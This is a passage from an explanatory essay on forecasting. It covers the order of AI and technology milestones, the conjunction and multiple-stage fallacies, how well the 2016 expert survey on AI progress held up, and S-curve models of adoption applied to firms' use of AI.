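There is no such formula for normally distributed arrival times. Labo reports that published calculations generally stop at four items because the integrals become so difficult. A forecaster can instead run a simulation that draws a random date for each milestone, sorts the dates, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each order appears. To include shared uncertainty, she can draw one value for the overall pace in each round and use it for every milestone.

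### When solar power undercuts a rival

Farmer and Lafond used cost data for solar modules to calculate the chance of one technology overtaking another. They compared solar with a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost, like that of coal, had no trend. They modeled both costs with their random-walk model. Solar module costs fell 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in log units, estimated from 33 yearly changes.

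To draw level, solar modules have to become three times cheaper relative to the rival. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so at 0.10 a year this takes 11 years, until 2024. The chance that solar is cheaper by a given year follows from the same kind of calculation as for two milestones. It is Φ of the expected difference in log cost, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Their formula gives these results for a rival with no random changes in cost, and for one whose cost varies as much from year to year as solar's:

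| Year | Solar cheaper than a rival with a constant cost | Solar cheaper than a rival as variable as solar |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 66% |
| 2033 | 78% | 71% |

Variation in the rival's cost doesn't change the expected date of overtaking, but it makes the order less certain before and after that date. Solar's improvement was one of the best documented in the data, and its rival was not improving. Yet nine years after the expected date, the chance that solar would be more expensive than its rival was more than one in five.

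The calculation assumes that the two costs vary independently, but a change in interest rates or the price of steel could affect both, and a shared change would partly cancel out in the comparison. Farmer and Lafond avoided naming a real rival because the full cost of solar electricity depends on installation, sunlight and storage as well as on modules. They still thought solar would probably overtake its competitors within 10 to 20 years, because it was improving so quickly while the cost of fossil fuels had not fallen over the long term.

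### When the order is predictable

A large expected gap between two milestones is one reason to be confident about their order. If their delays are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one year, a forecaster needs an expected gap of 2.3 years to be 95% sure which comes first, and 3.3 years to be 99% sure. If the standard deviations are three years, the gaps must be about seven and ten years. The gap must still be this large after any change in pace, and a seven-year gap at today's pace shrinks to less than two years if progress runs four times as fast.

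Order is also predictable when one event requires another. Sometimes the requirement follows from definitions. The best score on a benchmark can't reach 95% before it has reached 90%. In other cases the requirement is physical. Factory owners could not redesign their plants around electric motors until they had a supply of electricity. In both cases, the wait between the two events may be impossible to forecast, but their order is certain.

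If one event can cause another but isn't required for it, we can be less sure which will come first. Programmers' employment, for example, could fall because of a recession rather than AI. A forecaster who claims that one event must come before another therefore has to show that the second can't happen without the first.

A forecast that one AI ability must come before another is only as certain as the claim that the second requires the first. Such a claim is wrong if the first ability is just the usual route to the second and not the only one. For example, the machines that beat world chess champions could do little except play chess, though chess players might once have supposed that a machine would need broad intelligence to win.

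### Long stories and the conjunction rule

Forecasts of order often take the form of a story in which each event leads to the next. *AI 2027* is a long example. Such stories are subject to the conjunction rule, a basic law of probability. Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Each detail added to a story either leaves its probability the same or lowers it. The exact probability comes from multiplying the chances of the steps, each on the condition that all the earlier steps have happened:

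P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true. At 80% per step, the chance is 11%.

People often judge a series of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high,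 although adding an event cannot make a forecast more likely.

The same thing happened when the analysts considered a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Their average probability estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory estimates. But the difference between the groups is hard to explain unless the added cause made the outcome seem more likely.

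Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both will happen. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. In another of their experiments, which supports this, they told students that a survey had picked a Mr F. at random. 58% judged it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers made the man over 55 an unrelated Mr G., his age no longer helped to explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the share fell to 29%.

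Stories about the future usually give a cause for each event, which encourages the conjunction fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* warns futurists that extra details can make a prediction more plausible while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination or show that an outcome is feasible, but considered them highly misleading as the main way to estimate a probability.

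### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky later warned about the opposite mistake, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities.

The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

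According to Arbital, a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015. The mistake was more likely in the last two stages. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chance of winning the fifth should be higher than it first seemed. The formula for a conjunction requires this adjustment, since each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but it is hard to revise one's beliefs as much for an imagined surprising success as for a real one.

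Shared uncertainty about pace creates the same problem in AI forecasts. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Three milestones each have a 90% chance of arriving by a given year if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, so each has a 50% chance overall. The chance that all three arrive by then is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%, not the 12.5% found by multiplying the three 50% chances. If one milestone arrives by that year, fast progress becomes much more likely, and the chance of a second rises to 82%. If two arrive, the chance of the third is 89%.

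Two other errors can make the result too low. Forecasters tend to choose middling probabilities, and small underestimates build up over many stages. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 60%, but a forecaster who puts each at 85% gets only 20%. Forecasters also list stages that turn out to be optional. Silver's sixth stage was a contested party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates beforehand.

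Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He pointed out that his probabilities had been conditional from the start and said he saw no significant alternative to the route he had described. He agreed that it is hard to update enough when imagining that earlier stages succeeded, and thought this a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But businesses routinely multiply stage probabilities to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he thought they do much better this way than by guessing the total.

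Kaufman has the stronger argument about the method as a whole. Multiplication is correct when the probabilities are conditional and every stage is necessary, and one forecast about Trump can't show that people usually get those inputs wrong. But the errors Yudkowsky identified are real, and avoiding multiplication doesn't remove them. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many alternative routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the outcome has an 18% chance, but estimating each route at 8% raises the total to 57%.

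The objection about optional stages has little force against a forecast of order, because a forecast that five events will happen in a given sequence is wrong if even one is out of place. The objection matters much more for a forecast of the final outcome, which many sequences may lead to. In the example with average waits of one to five years, the most likely order has only a 4% chance, but all five milestones have a 97% chance of arriving within 20 years.

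## Which AI abilities were expected first and which came first

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI systems would be able to do 32 tasks, from winning at poker to writing a bestselling novel. AI systems have since done many of them, so the estimates are a rare test of how well experts can predict the order in which AI abilities arrive.

### What the researchers predicted

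For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. Each respondent considered only a few of the survey's 32 AI milestones, chosen at random, so each milestone was considered by between 24 and about 50 people.

The questions came in two forms. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both, but the two groups often disagreed.

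AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the median answers to both forms of the question. Respondents who named years gave an even chance of an AI system writing a school history essay that would get high marks within 7 years, and a simple sorting program in Python within 10. Respondents who gave probabilities put the essay at 25% within 10 years and the Python program at 50%. The change in wording reversed the expected order of the two abilities, and the Python program came first.

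### Levermore's check in 2023

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. The survey had defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023 with what the experts had expected to be feasible 5.5 years after the survey.

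He judged that AI systems had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many rulings were debatable. He estimated from the experts' probabilities that they had expected about 9.

The experts judged the overall pace about right. Their Brier score was 0.21, or 0.19 in a second version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023). They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

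The total was so accurate partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The experts had given eight milestones at least an even chance by then, and AI systems had reached only four of them:

- winning the World Series of Poker
- grouping images of unfamiliar kinds of object
- learning to sort very long lists of numbers
- answering simple factual questions

The four expected milestones that AI had not reached were beating the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds, beating the best players at StarCraft II, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' training, and folding laundry. AI systems had reached six milestones that the experts had given less than an even chance. They could write simple Python programs, transcribe speech in noisy places, answer open-ended questions, answer questions that have no settled answer, explain their moves in games, and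 produce video of a scene from a new angle. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster in text and coding than the experts expected, and more slowly in games and robotics.

To test whether the experts knew anything about order, Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones, but he shuffled them only once. Under his scoring method, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the real forecasts beat shuffled ones by only about half as much as his comparison suggests.

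A forecaster who knew nothing about individual milestones could also have done nearly as well as the experts. If they had expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met and given each a 28% chance, they would have scored 0.22. This is partly because Levermore's method penalises the experts unfairly, as he acknowledges. If the experts gave a milestone a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, he scored them as if they had said 10% at 5.5 years, although a smooth curve through their answers would give a higher probability. This rounding lowered their probabilities for all six surprises, which account for about 70% of the experts' total error.

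### Counting the reversed pairs

Another way to test the forecasts is to ignore the probabilities and count how many pairs of milestones arrived in the expected order. The table shows 12 of the 32 milestones, with both kinds of median forecast and Levermore's rulings. A question mark means the ruling is doubtful.

| Milestone | Years until an even chance | Chance within ten years | Reached by February 2023? |
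|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | No (?) |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 5 | 70% | No (?) |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 50% | Yes (?) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | No |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 6 | 40% | No |
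| Write a high-marking school history essay | 7 | 25% | No (?) |
| Transcribe speech in noisy places as well as a person | 10 | 65% | Yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 50% | Yes (?) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% | No |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 50 | 5% | No |

The rulings show which of two milestones came first only if AI systems had reached one and not the other. For example, they had learned to write Python programs but not to fold laundry, although the experts expected laundry folding about four and a half years sooner. These 12 milestones form 32 such pairs. The experts gave the same date for both milestones in three pairs. Of the other 29, 18 followed the expected order and 11 reversed it.

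The full list of 32 milestones gives 220 pairs. The experts gave different dates for the two milestones in 162 of these pairs, and they had the order right in 105, or 65%. The rate rises to 74% if the milestones are ranked by their estimated chance of arriving within ten years. It is 67% with the combined medians that Grace and colleagues published for all but one of the milestones.

Guessing would get about half the pairs right. But the pairs overlap heavily, and a single surprise such as Python affects 22 of them, so a rate well above half can easily arise by luck. If the experts' dates were unrelated to events, they would still get at least 65% of pairs right about one time in seven, and the ten-year probabilities would get at least 74% right about one time in forty. The experts probably knew something about the order, but the evidence is much weaker than 220 independent comparisons would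 provide.

Their mistakes also tended to cluster by field. In 33 of the 57 reversed pairs, the late milestone was a game or a robotics task. Delays that affect a whole field move its milestones together, so a forecaster may rank robotics tasks correctly and still be wrong about whether robots or chatbots will improve first.

Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Levermore's rulings are too old to show whether they were, and a "No" in the table does not mean that AI systems still can't do the task. AI systems could write the school essay by January 2024. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. If that marking is sound, an ability that the experts expected in about 2051 arrived some 25 years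 early, a far larger error than any found by 2023.

### When an ability counts as reached

Several rulings depend on conditions that a short label leaves out. The Python milestone required a system to write a sorting program from only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The language models that write such programs were trained on many copies of them. If that disqualifies them, the table has 6 reversed pairs out of 24 instead of 11 out of 29.

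The StarCraft milestone called for a system that played from video of the screen. AlphaStar, built by Google's DeepMind, reached the game's top league in 2019, but it received data from the game's software instead. For simple factual questions, the survey required better answers than an expert with internet access would give, and it is debatable whether any chatbot met that standard in early 2023. The school essay had to get high marks and pass plagiarism detectors, and Levermore judged that milestone only a few months after ChatGPT's release.

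Go is a clearer example of how a condition can change the date. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began. The survey asked when a system would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AI Impacts estimated that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Levermore judged that no system had met the condition by 2023. AI therefore beat the best Go players before it could write Python programs, but only with far more practice than a human gets.

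The survey's word "feasible" creates a different problem, because it refers to what a laboratory could do, not what any laboratory has done. A task can therefore be feasible without anyone having publicly demonstrated it. A company with billions of dollars to spend has far more reason to build a system that writes code than an Angry Birds champion. If both became feasible in the order the experts expected, but companies worked only on the code, Levermore would still record the pair as reversed. He recognised that his count was probably conservative for this reason.

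An AI model's benchmark score can depend on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session.

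If the milestone is 90% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra either reached it that day or missed it by 27 points, depending on which score is used. Any event between that day and the day a model passes 90% with the standard software therefore comes after the milestone on one definition and before it on the other. Both scores are valid, but the standard one is better for comparing models, while the other is closer to what a customer with the same features could get from Astra. Forecasters have to specify in advance which score counts, just as they have to specify how to treat cheating when they forecast METR's time horizon.

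### Tasks and jobs in an impossible order

The 2016 survey also asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them.

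High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task, and full automation of labour means that they can do every job. Because jobs consist of tasks, full automation can't come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the combined forecasts of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation within 122.

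Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The difference was even larger among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Their median probability within 20 years was 10% for high-level machine intelligence and 0.01% for full automation.

The questions asked before the jobs question may explain part of this. Respondents first considered four particular jobs. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and said when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in general.

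AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with few changes to the questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the latest edition, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The contradiction has persisted in every edition:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job | Gap |
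|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for every task in the 2022 survey, probably because of rounding.) According to Portfolio, the team that ran the latest survey does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording contribute. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for every job moved 48 years earlier. Anyone using these surveys to estimate the time between the two milestones would have had to revise the estimate by 35 years within a year, and the new estimate would still have put the milestones in the wrong order.

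The answers differ between editions partly because different groups of researchers responded. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered authors at two conferences, while the 2024 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals. Only 10% replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026.

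A separate follow-up, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), resurveyed in 2019 people who had answered in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the follow-up reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, which makes much of its data hard to compare with the other editions. This limits its use for tracking how the same researchers changed their minds.

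In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combines the answers about tasks and jobs into a single estimate of when machines will surpass people. This is a reasonable way to get one date from two groups who were asked nearly the same thing, but it can't show which group was more accurate or recover an order that the answers contradict.

The same effect makes it risky to compare a forecast about a task with one about a job. AI Impacts warns that readers could conclude from the published timeline that AI research is harder to automate than mathematical research. The mathematics question was about one task, proving publishable theorems, while the other was about the whole job of an AI researcher. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, just as reading scans is only part of a radiologist's.

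Comparisons within the jobs question are safer, because the same people considered all four jobs. Among respondents who named years, the median time until an even chance of automation was 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. *AI 2027* describes nearly the reverse order, with AI research automated before most other work. The 2016 respondents were AI researchers, so they knew that job better than the other three, but they may have been inclined to think it unusually hard to automate.

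### Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University ranked 702 American occupations by how likely it was that computers and robots could take them over. They first judged 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest, using nine characteristics they thought would hold automation back, such as the need for manual dexterity, originality or persuasion.

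In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They expected transport, office and factory work to be automated first, and progress then to slow until engineers learned to reproduce creative and social intelligence. They generally rated jobs with higher pay and more education as safer.

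A decade later, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, found instead that higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed to language models. The paper counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Frey and Osborne had given writers and authors about a 4% chance of automation and dishwashers 77%, but Eloundou and colleagues placed writers among the most exposed occupations and found no exposed tasks in dishwashing.

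The two rankings agree on some jobs, such as tax preparer, which comes near the top of both. They also measure different things, since Frey and Osborne included robots and asked about whole jobs, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and asked about time saved on tasks. A writer who works twice as fast may keep her job, so Frey and Osborne may still be right about writers despite the high exposure. But that exposure counts against the reason they gave for ranking writers so low, which was that originality would be one of the last abilities computers acquired.

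### Moravec's paradox

Applying what is now called Moravec's paradox would have improved the 2016 forecasts. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that the abilities to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard, but may need much less computation.

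The survey included three tasks for robots: folding laundry, assembling LEGO and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. By February 2023, AI systems had done none of these but had reached ten other milestones, which gives 30 pairs of one robot task and one reached milestone. Someone who expected the robot tasks to come last would have been right about all 30. The experts ordered 12 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly, and expected both milestones at the same time in the other 12.

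The rule works less well for perception. Levermore judged that by 2023 AI systems could transcribe noisy speech, group images of unfamiliar objects and produce video of a scene from a new angle, all of which depend on sight or hearing. The systems could not yet match the best Putnam entrants or prove publishable theorems, the two purest tests of abstract reasoning in the survey. Pairing each of the three perception tasks with each of the two reasoning tasks gives six pairs, and Moravec's paradox, read as a prediction, wrongly puts the reasoning task first in all of them.

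Moravec's paradox also leaves it unclear where some abilities belong. It suggests that conversation should be hard for computers, because young children learn to talk without lessons, and that writing an essay should be easy, because it takes people years of schooling. Language models learned both from the same text. The amount of available training data may predict AI progress better than the age of the human ability. The internet supplied a vast amount of writing and code, but no comparable record of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt. If data is the better predictor, robots should catch up quickly if someone finds a cheap way to collect such a record, a change that evolutionary history gives no reason to expect.

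## How fast people and firms take up a new technology

An AI system can pass a test years before most firms use it. Forecasting when half of US firms will use AI means forecasting diffusion, which usually follows an S-shaped curve. Use rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. It assumes that growth depends on how many people already use the technology and how much room is left below the ceiling:

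dU/dt = g U (1 − U/L)

Here U is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, dU/dt is the speed at which that share is rising, L is the ceiling, and g is the growth rate when hardly anyone has adopted yet. While U is small, the bracket is close to 1 and use grows almost exponentially. Growth in percentage points is fastest when U reaches half of L. If the share at the start is U₀, the share after t years is:

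U(t) = L / (1 + ((L − U₀)/U₀) e^(−gt))

A logistic curve can't start from zero, because the first users have nobody to copy. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this in 1969 by letting some people adopt on their own initiative. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the many models that other researchers have since built on his. The original is:

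dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, so U = L × F. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which people who haven't adopted do so on their own initiative. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much existing users add to that rate. Solving the equation gives:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years.

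In the Bass model, a product with p = 0.03 (independent adoption) and q = 0.38 (imitation) reaches 3.6% of its eventual users in the first year, mostly on their own initiative. By the time half have adopted, imitation adds 0.19 to the yearly adoption rate among the rest, more than six times p. Adoptions peak after about six years, and 81% of eventual users have the product after ten. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, with q as the growth rate.

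Both models assume that there is a fixed ceiling on adoption and that users never stop using the product. Later versions relax these assumptions. In some, a falling price speeds up adoption, and one adds a term for people who stop using the product.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose two technologies both start at 2% of firms and have a growth rate of 0.7 a year. One will level off at 20% and the other at 80%.

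| Years from start | Use with a 20% ceiling | Use with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 13% | 24% |
| 6 | 18% | 50% |
| 8 | 19% | 70% |

After two years the curves are 1.3 points apart, and after eight years they are 51 points apart. Forecasting is harder than this suggests because the growth rate is also unknown. A technology with an 80% ceiling and a growth rate of 0.6 reaches 3.6% of firms after one year and 6.3% after two. Both figures are within a tenth of a point of the curve with the 20% ceiling, but this technology reaches 61% of firms after eight years.

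People who fit S-curves to early data tend to put the ceiling too low. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) notes that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. As researchers add later data, their estimates of imitation tend to fall.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves for decades, describes the same bias. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), he says he usually makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

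*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to estimate the error in an S-curve's projected ceiling. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.) The rule is little help early on, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to know whether the data cover half the curve. When 10% of firms use a technology, adoption is halfway to a 20% ceiling but only an eighth of the way to an 80% ceiling. The rule also assumes that growth is logistic.

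*Forecasting with growth curves* (Meade and Islam, 1995) fitted 17 models to 20 years of data on telephone use, in 25 series from 15 countries, and compared the forecasts with the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic and the Gompertz curve, whose growth peaks earlier, at 37% of the ceiling, did significantly better than some more elaborate models. *Technological forecasting* (Meade and Islam, 1998), which tested 29 models on simulated data, found it easier to identify a suitable class of models than the best model. Averaging several models' forecasts tended to work better than relying on any single model.

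Langrené and colleagues describe another way to cope with short records. A forecaster can start from the values of p and q for similar products and revise them as sales figures arrive. The early forecast then depends mostly on which products she considers similar.

### What earlier technologies suggest

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the classic study of diffusion, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted a separate logistic curve to each American region's use of hybrid seed, with its own starting date, growth rate and ceiling. In Iowa, hybrid seed went from about 10% to 90% of the corn acreage in roughly four years. Farmers in parts of the South started about a decade later and switched more slowly. Griliches attributed much of the difference to profit, both for farmers and for the seed companies, which had to breed suitable varieties for each region.

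Electric motors spread through American factories much more slowly. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that they supplied under 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. He also reports that only 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, 60 years after the first industrial robot was installed, while the share of adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% in five years.

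Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn made the broadest comparison in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. The lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Part of that decline could come from the data, which end in the early 2000s, too early to show a 45-year lag for a technology invented in the 1980s. The lag also runs only until a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it.

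A forecaster can turn these histories into dates for AI. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, ln(U/(1 − U)) rises by g every year, so two observations are enough to calculate g. In early October 2026, 24.6% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. On this curve, going from 24.6% to 50% takes 1.12/g years.

| Comparison | Observed change | Growth rate (g) | Half of US firms use AI by |
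|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 10% to 90% in 4 years | 1.10 | Late 2027 |
| Social media among US adults | 5% to 40% in 5 years | 0.51 | End of 2028 |
| AI in US firms so far | 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 0.50 | End of 2028 |
| Electric motors in US factories | 5% to 50% in 20 years | 0.15 | 2034 |
| Computers at work in the US | 24.6% to 49.8% in 13 years | 0.09 | 2039 |

The dates differ by 12 years entirely because of the choice of comparison. The share of employed American adults who used a computer at work in 1984 was also 24.6%, so the last row needs almost no calculation.

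Projecting from AI's own record gives about the same date for half of US firms using AI as projecting from social media's, but only if every firm eventually uses it. If at most 60% of firms ever do, the projected date is around the start of 2030, and if at most 40% do, adoption never reaches half. On METR's fastest and slowest trends, AI systems become able to do four-week tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. Half of US firms might be using AI before the end of that period or more than a decade after it.

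The histories also measure different things. The figures for electric motors measure a share of power, so a factory with one small motor adds little to them. The Census survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot once in two weeks the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. The history of electric motors is therefore a poor guide to the Census figure, though it may be a good guide to deeper use of AI.

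All the technologies in the table also succeeded. Langrené and colleagues describe how the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 never caught on, even though its supporters considered it much better than the standard layout. Including only successful technologies in the comparison makes the ceiling look too high.

### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its launch. It had 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The number doubled about every eight months until October 2025, but grew by only half over the next 11 months.

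A logistic curve through these three points levels off at about 1.45 billion users. That estimate deserves little trust because it is close to the latest count, as one would expect from Van den Bulte and Lilien's work. If the last count had been 8% higher, at 1.3 billion, the estimated ceiling would have been 17% higher, at about 1.7 billion. ChatGPT is also only one product, so its growth could slow because people are switching to competitors.

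According to surveys of individuals cited in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of American adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. Over the same period, the share of workers using it for work rose from 33% to 41%.

### What the Census Bureau's change of question did

The Census Bureau has asked US businesses about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. A new round goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. At first, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. By September 2025 the share was 10%.

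In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to 17.3%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Bureau's figures, shows the share passing 18% in January 2026 and 22% in August, and reaching 24.6% in early October.

| Data used | First figure | Last figure | Growth per year | Points per year |
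|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old question | 3.7% (Sept 2023) | 10% (Sept 2025) | 64% | 3.2 |
| Broader question | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (Oct 2026) | 49% | 8.3 |
| Both joined together | 3.7% (Sept 2023) | 24.6% (Oct 2026) | 85% | 6.8 |

Joining the two series gives a growth rate of 85% a year, faster than either series grew on its own. The new wording added 7.3 points in two months, as much as actual growth added over the next 11 months.

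Even with the two series kept apart, it is unclear whether growth in AI use sped up or slowed, because it rose in percentage points but fell in percentage terms. If the broader question had multiplied every earlier answer by the same factor, the percentage growth rates would be comparable, and growth would have slowed. But Goldschlag found that the gap between the two measures differed widely by industry, and it also differs by firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use was around 12% in September 2025 on the old question and around 30% by February 2026 on the new one.

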